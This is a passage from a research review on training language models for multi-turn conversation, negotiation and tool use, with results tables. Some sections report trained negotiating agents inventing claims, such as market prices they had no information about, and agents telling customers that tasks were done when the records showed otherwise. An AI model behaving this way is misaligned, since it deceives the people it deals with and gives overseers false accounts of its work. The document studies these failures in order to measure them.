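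This stage teaches the model to wait, but it can also make the model wait too long. The second stage therefore compares two copies of the model on the same problem. The teacher is the original model, which gets all the pieces as a list in one message and writes a solution. The student is the copy in training. It goes through the conversation turn by turn, writing its own replies. At the last turn, the training program runs through the teacher's solution token by token and compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token. The loss is

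$$L=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\Big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,m_t)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,m_t)\Big],\qquad m_t=\tfrac12(p_t+q_t),$$

where $Y$ is the set of positions in the solution, $p_t$ the teacher's probabilities at position $t$ and $q_t$ the student's. KL is the same measure of difference that RLHF uses to keep a model close to its starting point. The bracket is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two copies agree exactly.

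Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The teacher gives the right one a probability of 90%, but the student gives it only 30% because of its earlier replies. The loss at that position is about 0.21. If the student's probability rises to 80%, the loss falls to about 0.01. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas a reward for the final answer would give it one number for the whole conversation. The student also doesn't need a better model to learn from.

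Training changed only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. These are the percentages of correct answers on 103 new problems, with ten runs of each:

| Model | Single message, before | Single message, after | Split, before | Split, after | Split after, as a share of single before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
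| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, but accuracy on single messages fell by 7.6 points for the smallest model and by 4.4 points for OLMo 2. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap for every model, but with only 103 problems, a loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

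Three of the five models also used 26% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation because they stopped writing long solutions before receiving the full problem. The number of turns hardly changed.

In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning alone raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the comparison with the teacher raised it to 60.0 when the student's earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7 when the student wrote them itself. Learning to wait accounted for less than half of the total gain, and most of the rest depended on the student practicing with its own replies.

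Besides guessing early, the original models made no attempt at an answer in 5% to 22% of conversations, even after the user had revealed everything. Training reduced this to 1% to 3%.

### Prompts and new tasks

Chen, Wu and Leskovec told five models not to guess, to wait until they had every number, and then to answer immediately. Scores rose by about seven points for OLMo 2 and Phi-4 but fell for the other three, with Llama 3.1 8B dropping from 44.7 to 31.3. All five scored lower when GPT-4o-mini decided when there was enough information to answer. One might expect an instruction to correct a mere bad habit, but these results were mixed at best, so recognising when a problem is complete may be a real weakness, even in models that can solve the complete problem.

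The mathematics-trained models received brief instruction tuning, on final answers only, to transfer the skill to other tasks. This used 45 to 67 examples for function calls and 96 to 201 for database queries, and took 0.7 to 6 hours on one A100 data-centre chip. Scores in split conversations rose from 28–45 to 65–89 on function calls, and from 25–40 to 51–82 on database queries.

Some of that improvement has nothing to do with conversation. After retraining, Phi-4 scored 89.0 on function calls, well above the 74.5 it originally scored when given the whole instruction in one message. The checker for this task requires an exact format, which Phi-4 often got wrong before the new examples taught it. The published results don't include the retrained models' single-message scores on these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the format and how much from handling conversation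 better.

### Comparing training methods

*MAIGO* applies a similar idea to the middle of the conversation as well as the end. For each reply the model writes during training, a slowly updated copy of the model is given only the user's messages and computes its own probabilities for the same words. At the last turn, the copy is also given the complete instruction. If a reply makes sense only because of an earlier mistake, the copy assigns it a low probability, so training discourages it.

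Zheng and colleagues compared this with three other methods, each with 100 training steps and the same prompts. One was ordinary instruction tuning, and another was GRPO with a correctness check. The last, RLSTA, is a version of GRPO that uses the model's behaviour on whole instructions as a guide. The scores are averages over mathematics, function calls, database queries and code:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, whole | Qwen2.5 7B, split | Qwen2.5 3B, whole | Qwen2.5 3B, split |
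|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 43.5 |
| Instruction tuning | 77.5 | 53.0 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 46.1 |
| RLSTA | 79.4 | 57.6 | 65.6 | 47.9 |
| MAIGO | 78.6 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 58.2 |

MAIGO raised the larger model's score by 13 points when instructions were split across a conversation, compared with 5 points for the best alternative. Scores changed little when instructions were given whole. More than half of MAIGO's gain came from function calls, the task on which deleting the model's replies had helped most. Without the training on middle turns, the score still reached 61.6, so learning to give a good final answer despite a messy conversation accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

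The comparison is uneven despite the equal number of steps, because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was about 17 times higher for MAIGO than for GRPO and RLSTA. Reinforcement learning often needs smaller steps, but 100 steps at the lower rate may have changed the models very little. Imitation may still help despite the poor result for instruction tuning, since the examples of waiting in *Found in Conversation* raised one model's score by 11 points.

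### Turning dialogue into tool calls

All these experiments use tasks with a fixed answer. A whole negotiation can't be put into a single message, so there is no equivalent of the FULL score to recover. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the exchange and found unused ability here too.

Many recent models have been trained extensively with tools, such as search engines and code interpreters. The model calls a tool, reads the result, reasons about it and calls another. Chen, Lin and colleagues had the models converse in the same way, which they call Tool-Mediated Interaction. The model makes an offer by calling a function named "interact" with its message, and the function returns the seller's reply. The weights, goals and permitted moves are the same as in ordinary chat.

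This format also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, which chat systems usually discard. The improvement could therefore come from the tool format or from the retained reasoning. To separate the two, they also ran Qwen3.8-Flash in ordinary chat with its reasoning retained:

| Outcome | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, reasoning discarded | Chat, reasoning retained | Tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
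| Social goals (SOTOPIA) | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation obtained ($0 to $2) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Buyer's bargaining margin | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

SOTOPIA is a set of role-plays in which each character has a private goal. The bargaining margin measures how far the price falls below the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets. If the buyer is aiming for \$60 and the seller for \$100, the midpoint is \$80, so a price of \$80 gives the buyer a margin of 0 and a price of \$60 gives a margin of 1. A margin of 0.51 corresponds to a price of about \$70, and 0.73 to about \$65. Failed negotiations count as 0.

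Retaining the reasoning in ordinary chat accounts for little of the improvement. It raised the bargaining margin by 0.06, about a quarter of the total gain, and slightly lowered the other three scores. Most of the improvement came with the tool format. But the tool format was not tested with the reasoning discarded, so the format and the retained reasoning may work only together. The instructions also differed slightly between the formats.

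DeepSeek-v4-Flash improved as well. Its margin rose from 0.38 to 0.51 and its SOTOPIA score from 8.09 to 8.41. Its average donation rose by only two cents, which could be chance. The model can't retain its reasoning in ordinary chat, so this experiment couldn't separate the two causes for it.

The better results seem to come partly from a few simple tactics. Buyers opened lower in the tool format, by 3.7% of the listing price on average. They then conceded more but still paid 2% less. In the charity task, the conversation ended as soon as the other side named a donation, so suggesting a small sum at the start reduced the amount raised. Qwen raised 21 cents more in the tool format from the 88 simulated donors to whom it had suggested less than a dollar only in chat. It raised no more in the tool format from the 96 donors to whom it had not suggested less than a dollar in either format.

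The models did this with 42% to 82% fewer reasoning tokens per move than in ordinary chat with reasoning. All their partners were simulated, so it is uncertain how people would have responded. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4o both played the other characters and scored the conversations.

### What does recovery prove?

The strongest evidence that the ability is present but unused comes from the experiments that changed no weights. If a model bargains better through tool calls, or solves a problem once its earlier replies are removed, it must already have had the skill.

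Recovery through training is slightly weaker evidence, because even brief training can teach something new. Chen, Wu and Leskovec reduced this doubt by rebuilding the first training stage for Llama 3.1 8B so that the model itself wrote every example reply. It still scored 70.1, compared with 71.7 for the usual version. The model could therefore already produce the solutions it learned to give in conversation, but the habit of waiting and the ability to tell when a problem was complete may still have been new.

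These tests reward waiting much more than asking, so a good score doesn't show that a model has learned to ask good questions. The simulated user also never changes his mind, unlike the users in the conversations that Tack and colleagues designed. In a small trial with 20 problems, the retrained Llama did almost as well when the user gave false figures and later corrected them (69.5% against 71.0%), but correcting a single number is much simpler than changing the goal.

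These experiments can't identify which stage of training caused the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec blame post-training that rewards the next reply, and Liu and colleagues similarly blame training models to be helpful, but the models they retrained were all finished assistants. A base model learns to continue text consistently with what came before, which could already make it stick to its earlier guesses. Instruction tuning might add the habit of always giving an answer, and RLHF might strengthen that habit. The same retraining could fix the problem whichever of these stages caused it.

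Repeating the deletion experiment on a model at each stage of its training would help to show when the habit formed. Tülu 3 would be suitable because its copies from each stage are public. If deleting the model's own replies helped the instruction-tuned copy very little but helped the copy after preference training a lot, preference training would be the likely cause. If it helped both equally, the habit must have formed before preference training.

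## Does training on whole interactions remove the weakness?

Training on whole interactions makes small language models much better at the tasks they train on, and it often helps with closely related ones. The gains are less reliable in unfamiliar games and with new partners. Some kinds of training also damage other skills, especially when the model only imitates recorded games.

Three tests help to judge this kind of training: whether the model does better on new examples of the tasks it practised, whether it also improves on other kinds of task or with new partners, and whether it keeps its other abilities. Nearly all the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion parameters. Small models break rules and give in more often than the best current ones, so the same practice might do less for a stronger model.

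### Whose mistakes does the model see?

Ordinary training on dialogue uses recorded conversations. The model learns, for example, to write a good fourth reply after three replies that someone else wrote. In real use, the model has written the first three replies itself, and one of them may contain a mistake that the recorded replies didn't. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift.

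A model that conducts the whole conversation during training does meet its own mistakes. But the reward then usually arrives only at the end, and the training program has to share it among the turns. Here is an invented dinner conversation of five turns, which starts with a 50% chance of success and ends in failure:

| Turn | What the model does | Chance of success afterwards | Change | GRPO advantage |
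|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about diets | 65% | +15 | −1 |
| 2 | Asks about the budget | 75% | +10 | −1 |
| 3 | Proposes a suitable menu | 85% | +10 | −1 |
| 4 | Adds a dessert the vegan guest can't eat | 5% | −80 | −1 |
| 5 | Writes the shopping list | 0% | −5 | −1 |

Ideally, each turn would get credit for the change it made, but GRPO scores only the final result. If half the conversations in the group succeed, every turn of a failed one gets an advantage of −1, so training discourages the question about diets as strongly as it discourages the dessert.

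Averaging over many conversations eventually corrects this, because the question turns up more often in successes than in failures, but it requires a lot of data. If asking about diets raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 conversations with the question and 200 without it to clearly distinguish the difference from chance.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, tackle both problems with a method called REFUEL. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues each conversation to the end, where a reward model scores it. The two conversations are identical up to that turn, so earlier turns can't explain a difference in their scores. Training adjusts the model so that

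$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]\approx r(y)-r(y').$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi$ is the updated one. $r(y)$ is the score of the whole conversation that followed reply $y$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $y$ led to a score one point higher than $y'$ did and $\eta$ is 0.5, the target is to raise the odds of $y$ against $y'$ by about 65%. In the dinner example, replaying the conversation from turn four with a vegan dessert would show where it went wrong. A single pair is still noisy, because luck in the later turns also affects the scores.

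Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way, with Llama 3.1 70B as the user. They also trained copies with the same update rule but with recorded conversations, or on the last reply only. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with those of the original Llama 3 8B in 500 conversations. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won:

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
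|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, recorded history and replies | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 |
| Last reply, recorded history | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Any reply, recorded history | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| Last reply, own history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Any reply, own history (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 |

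REFUEL did best of the trained models on every turn except the first. It led the much larger Llama 3.1 70B by only three or four points in the last two turns, which could be chance with 500 conversations. Using the model's own history made a bigger difference in a simpler test, where the user's questions came from a fixed list. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons on one data set, compared with 34.4% for the version with recorded histories, but the gap was only four points on another data set.

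The first row is direct evidence for the strong form of the thesis, because it compares the same model on a task with several turns before and after static preference training. Training on recorded last replies left the model about as good as before on the first turn but worse on every later one. DPO and a third algorithm, RLOO, showed the same pattern, with all their later turns also below 50%. The recorded replies may have been poor material, since they brought little or no improvement on the first turn either.

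### Giving each turn its own reward

Another way to share credit is to measure progress after every turn. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to persuade a simulated person, played by a larger model with fixed weights. After each exchange, the training program asks a copy of the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then discards the copy so that the questions never enter the conversation.

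If $B_t$ is the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no" after turn $t$, the reward for that turn is

$$r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}.$$

Suppose $B$ starts at −0.4 and then goes to −0.1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The five turns earn 0.15, 0.15, −0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, so training can discourage the third turn even though the conversation ended well. The rewards always add up to half the total change in $B$, so the model can't earn more by dragging out the conversation.

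With these rewards added to the outcome reward, the model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on outcome rewards alone and 25.8% for the best off-the-shelf model. The two trained versions differed by 20 scenarios. The tests used the same simulated person as the training, though Liu and colleagues report that the skill also carried over when other models played that person.

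### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same reasoning to ordinary assistance. They score a reply $m$ by the expected quality of the whole conversation that it leads to:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{whole conversation})\mid\text{conversation up to and including } m\big].$$

In the dinner example, where $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average $R$ is the chance of success after the reply. In CollabLLM, $R$ is the quality of the final result plus a judge model's rating of the conversation, minus a penalty for length. To estimate the average, CollabLLM has GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal and continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply.

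Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on document writing, programming and difficult mathematics. In the writing task, BLEU measures how closely the document matches the article the simulated user had in mind.

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code (% passed) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of high-reward conversations | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
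| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| DPO on fresh conversations | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is a relative figure comparing the last row with the prompted model. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. On documents, prompting alone produced more than half of the total improvement. The judge's rating of the model's interactivity doubled on that task, from 46 to 92, but the reward included a rating of interactivity. Conversations also got shorter, with the model writing 30% less in mathematics.

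The most informative comparison changes only how many future turns the reward covers. On documents, rewards that covered one to three future turns gave better results, shorter conversations and higher ratings than a reward with the same components that covered only the immediate reply. This supports the explanation that single-reply scoring undervalues questions, at least when the reward includes a realistic estimate of what they lead to. Wu and colleagues also report that the skill generalised to other kinds of data and that people preferred working with the trained model.

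### Practising when not to answer

A reward for the whole conversation can still encourage guessing if only correct answers earn it. Li et al. therefore also rewarded the model for declining to answer when it couldn't know the answer. In 10% of the training conversations, the simulated user withheld some of the facts, and the model earned its reward only by ending with the word "Abstain". With their method, models kept more of their single-message performance in sharded conversations.

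They also lengthened the conversations gradually. The model trained first on whole problems, then on problems split into two pieces. They added another piece whenever the model's average reward reached 80% of its level on whole problems, up to five pieces. Without this gradual increase, the model would get very few answers right early in training and so have very little to learn from.

Training used only mathematics and code. These are Qwen3-8B's scores before and after:

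| Task | Practised? | All pieces in one message | Split over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | yes | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 |
| Code | yes | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 |
| Database queries | no | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 |
| Calls to a program's functions | no | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 |

The method does fairly well on all three tests. Scores rose on new problems and on both unpractised tasks, though by only four points on function calls, and single-message scores hardly changed. The unpractised tasks also arrive in pieces, so they differ from the practised ones more in subject than in the kind of interaction. Across the four tasks, the model recognised that information was missing in 73.4% of incomplete conversations, up from 33.5%. Training it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this figure to 49.0% but hardly changed the share of performance it kept in conversation.

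Li et al. then varied the proportion of incomplete conversations for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Incomplete conversations in training | Share of performance kept (%) | Abstained when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Training on problems split across turns helped somewhat on its own, but it made the model slightly less willing to abstain. Shi and colleagues had found a similar drop with single-turn problems, and adding 10% unanswerable problems removed most of this effect. So multi-turn training has the same weakness as single-turn training if it never rewards abstaining. If it rewards abstaining too often, the model stops trying to solve the problem.

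### Learning from dialogue games

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of the three criteria in *Playpen*, which turns the clembench dialogue games into a training environment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven games, including Taboo, three versions of Wordle and a game about describing pictures. They tested it on new rounds of those games, on eight other games such as Codenames and map navigation, and on standard benchmarks.

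They compared imitation, DPO and GRPO. For imitation, the model learned from about 7,000 successful games that many other models had played. DPO started from the imitation-trained model and used pairs of better and worse play. One version compared whole dialogues, and the other compared single moves after the same history. For GRPO, the model played each round eight times and received the game's own quality score as its reward. GRPO was the only method in which the model learned from its own play during training.

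The table's game columns show clemscores, which combine the share of games completed with the quality of play. "Knowledge" combines MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and "Instructions" gives the score on IFEval, which tests whether models obey checkable constraints.

| Model and training | Practised games | New games | Knowledge | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
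| 8B, imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| 8B, imitation, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| 8B, imitation, then DPO on moves | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| 8B, GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| 8B, imitation, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |
| 70B, no further training | 37.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 | 85.2 |
| 70B, imitation | 53.6 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 79.4 |

For the 8B model, imitation passed only the first test. It doubled the score on the practised games, but slightly lowered it on new ones and lowered the knowledge score by 12 points. GRPO passed all three, with a smaller gain on the practised games, a larger one on the new games and almost no loss on the benchmarks. GRPO after imitation also did well on new games, but lost most of imitation's gain on the practised ones. It also lowered a combined score for logic and common-sense reasoning from 39 to 33.

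Surprisingly, GRPO helped more with new games than with practised ones, mostly because the model broke the rules of new games less often after training. It completed 67% of them, up from 55%, while its quality score rose from 45 to 50. The clemscore rose by nine points, and would have risen by about six if quality had stayed at 45. In the practised games, the model completed slightly fewer rounds but played better. It therefore seems to have learned general habits of valid play from GRPO more than strategies for particular games.

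Imitation may be less limited in larger models. The 70B model improved by seven points on new games after imitation, though its knowledge score fell by 16. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to train the 70B model with GRPO, so they established the advantage of reinforcement learning only for the 8B model.

*First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports large gains from imitation in a very small model. A two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 first learned to imitate whole successful games, which raised the share of games it completed from 29% to 86%. It then trained on single moves, with slightly more weight on short, clean replies. Completion barely changed, but quality rose from 53 to 64. A final stage added about a thousand moves rated by a larger model and a hundred examples of correcting badly formatted moves, and quality rose to 69. Over all three stages, the clemscore rose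 from 12 to 57.

The division between rule-following and good play is convincing, but the causes of the later gains are less certain. Training on single moves with equal weights gave a clemscore of 46, no better than the first stage, while the weighted version reached 53. Most of the weights were nearly equal, between 0.85 and 1, so the seven-point difference is hard to explain. Each score comes from a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

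In the organisers' final tests, the finished model gained 33 points on held-out rounds of familiar games and 6.5 on unfamiliar ones, and lost about two points on static tasks. Unlike the 8B Llama, it improved on unfamiliar games through imitation alone. This may be because it initially broke the rules in most games, and learning valid formatting could help in any game.

### Learning to bargain

Imitation and reinforcement learning also affect strategy differently. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained Qwen3-4B on six tasks in which it represents someone with private interests. Two involve haggling over a price, and the other four involve dividing items, dividing camping supplies, agreeing on a job contract and scheduling a meeting. The training method, SocialRL, rewards only the final result.

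The original model revealed and conceded too much. As a buyer on Craigslist, it mentioned its private target price in 53% of its messages and opened below that price in only 3% of games. In one negotiation over an item listed at \$275, it opened at its target of \$209 and eventually paid the full price. In the meeting and item-sharing tasks, it also often treated any agreement as a success, even one that was worthless to the person it represented.

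The table converts the model's average offers into dollars for that same item:

| Training | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| Imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| Imitation, then PPO | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Imitation taught the model to open with a low offer and keep its target secret, so that it mentioned the target in only 1% of messages. PPO then taught it to concede more slowly. PPO alone failed on this task because the original model almost never opened with a low offer, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward. Imitation can provide the missing behaviour in such cases, but it can also teach bad habits. In the camping task, the share of games in which the model conceded too much rose from 17% to 29% after imitation, then fell to 14% after PPO.

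Predicting the other side's reaction also helped, but only with training. Hua and colleagues trained models on examples that included a guess at what the partner wanted and a prediction of its next move. The average score on four tasks rose to 0.546, from 0.500 for imitating actions alone and 0.454 for the original model. Just asking the original model to reason this way lowered its score to 0.353. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, asking GPT-4 for a prediction was enough. A 4B model may be too weak to benefit without training.

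Training six models, each on a single task, raised the average score on the practised task from 0.39 to 0.62, about level with GPT-5.2 at 0.61 but below GPT-5.5 at 0.71. Skills transferred mainly between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the score in the other price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on that task raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. Across all 30 pairings of a practised task with an unpractised one, scores rose in 13 and fell in 17. Training on meeting scheduling, for example, lowered the job negotiation score from 0.48 to 0.31. Without the two price negotiation pairings, the average change was slightly negative.

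One model can still learn all six tasks. Hua and colleagues trained a single model on one task after another, and it averaged 0.63 when they ordered the tasks to limit interference and 0.56 when they used a deliberately bad order. They report no scores on general skills, so the third test remains unresolved.

They say the original model gives in too easily because instruction tuning and RLHF reward agreeable behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to resist giving in after those stages, but it doesn't include a version from before them for comparison.

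### Do the gains survive a new opponent?

A model that practises with one partner may learn that partner's quirks. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IB-RL* using Deal or No Deal, a game where two players divide items that each values differently. Some models trained against a partner that never changed. In the alternative, called isolated bilateral reinforcement learning, two models with separate weights and rewards learned by playing each other. In 30% of cases, one of them faced an older version of its partner.

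The table covers the nine-billion-parameter models. Earnings are the share of negotiations that end in a deal, multiplied by the average value the model gets from those deals, as a percentage of what it would get from taking every item. GLM-5.2 was never a training partner.

| Training partner | Deals with training partner (%) | Deals with GLM-5.2 (%) | Deals with its own copy (%) | Earnings from training partner | Earnings from GLM-5.2 |
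|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen 9B | 90 | 79 | 56 | 68 | 29 |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 | 88 | 46 | 53 | 52 |
| Learning partner, player A | 97 | 95 | 72 | 55 | 56 |
| Learning partner, player B | 97 | 93 | 71 | 79 | 63 |

The model that practised with a fixed Qwen lost more than half its earnings against a new opponent, so it had learned to exploit its particular partner. But practice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was also fixed but much stronger, carried over almost perfectly. The model that practised with DeepSeek reached a deal in only 46% of games against a copy of itself, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that it had specialised too narrowly. Stubbornness could also explain the low rate, since two players who both hold out for a good deal will often end up with none.

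Training with a learning partner gave the best results against GLM-5.2, but it didn't remove the problem entirely, as player B's earnings still fell from 79 to 63. Training with a strong, fixed partner produced most of the same improvement, so the choice of partner may matter as much as whether the partner learns.

In the second task, a model phones simulated customers about cars and tries to get permission to contact them again. Over three calls to each of 500 customers, the jointly trained 9B model succeeded in 59% of calls, compared with 53% for the best model trained with a fixed partner. A model trained with three different fixed partners succeeded in only 32%, so varying the partners doesn't by itself guarantee a more general skill. Joint training also requires separate rewards for the two models. When they shared one, success fell sharply, apparently because they learned to accommodate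 each other.

Training a model to win can make it less honest. The jointly trained 4B salesman succeeded more often than the version that had only imitated real calls, but its rate of unsupported claims rose from 10% to 29%. The SocialRL buyer learned to cite market prices it had no information about. Neither reward penalised invented claims reliably enough, and a model that wins more negotiations by making things up does not pass the test of losing nothing elsewhere.

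### Does game practice improve ordinary reasoning?

Interactive practice might even improve static skills. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a trading game against themselves. The same weights play both sides, so the opponent improves along with the model.

Some positions are better than others, and the reward has to allow for this. SPIRAL keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results in each game $G$ for each player $p$, and uses the advantage

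$$A=R-b_{G,p}.$$

The training method subtracts each player's average score from the result of a game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3, a draw, which scores 0, counts as −0.3 for the first player and +0.3 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

After training on games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although the training included none of that material. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7. The researchers found examples of habits that carried over from the games, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

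These large gains came from base models, which haven't yet learned to use their abilities well. On the mathematics test MATH500, game practice raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 73.4 to 78.2. Yin and colleagues had raised the same model from 71.6 to 79.2 by training it on single chat prompts with a reward model, so much of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning of almost any kind, with or without an opponent. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through post-training, gained only two points from the games, and its result is a better guide to what game practice would add to a finished assistant.

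## How reliable are models trained as tool-using agents?

The developers of the leading open models now train them partly by letting them act in software environments, so post-training no longer scores only single replies. Models trained this way can complete long tasks, but not reliably. In a test of 507 business tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all twenty attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks.

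### What do developers disclose about agent training?

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model to use tools. The company first generated many synthetic agent tasks. Language models simulated users with different personalities, and a judge model selected successful trajectories for Kimi K2 to imitate. The company then used reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Programs checked the results where possible, and Kimi K2 itself judged other outputs against written criteria.

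DeepSeek trained separate specialists for its V4 models with instruction tuning and GRPO, then merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. The merged model trained on its own output with the specialists as teachers, much as in *Found in Conversation*. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the agent training used real tools and that one cluster can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that training Kimi K3, a 2026 model, used 51 million sandboxes.

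These numbers measure the models' practice with software, but not any practice they had with people. A sandbox can run a program and return an error message, but another model or a person has to play the part of a customer or a rival negotiator.

Closed laboratories publish much less about their training. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to decide when and how to use tools, but it did not publish the tasks, the rewards or the share of training that involved a user. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much this kind of training contributes to a closed model's interactive skill, or lack of it.

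### Serving a customer under a policy

The best-known tests of agents that deal with customers are tau-bench and its successor, tau2-bench. In tau-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy on, for example, which tickets passengers may change. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. In tau2-bench, the customer can also act. For example, a support agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on the customer's phone, which the agent can't access.

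Yao and colleagues introduced tau-bench in 2024 and found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its tasks. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom part of tau2-bench.

A later version includes a banking test. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that an open model with 375 billion parameters beat both GPT-5.6 variants it was compared with on this test, but was well behind the closed models on expert-level science questions. If training on single problems had left this model especially weak at interaction, we would expect the opposite pattern.

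### Checking the records instead of the reply

GPT-5.2 had a near-perfect telecom score, but it succeeded in 46% of its attempts on Thinkingbox, a newer test of the same general kind. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced Thinkingbox in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Agents in the test work for a fictional shop, hotel chain and car insurer, and on the internal support desks of a fictional bank and consultancy.

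Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent has to get the booking reference and the exact preference from the guest, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket correctly. The simulated guest reveals the reference and preference only if the agent asks, whereas in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations the model usually received the facts whether it asked or not.

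An agent might tell the guest that it has added the request while the field in the booking is still empty. Someone reading only the conversation would judge the attempt successful, so Thinkingbox compares the whole database with the correct final state. Any missing, wrong or extra change fails the attempt.

Most failed attempts look like successes from the outside. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. A reward based only on how the last message looks would miss many of these failures.

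However, an agent that does the job but then describes it wrongly still passes in 477 of the 507 tasks, because the wording of the final message doesn't count in those tasks.

### The same task twenty times

Each model attempted every task twenty times from the same starting point. Two measures describe the results. If $\theta_x$ is the chance that an agent completes task $x$, and there are $M$ tasks, then

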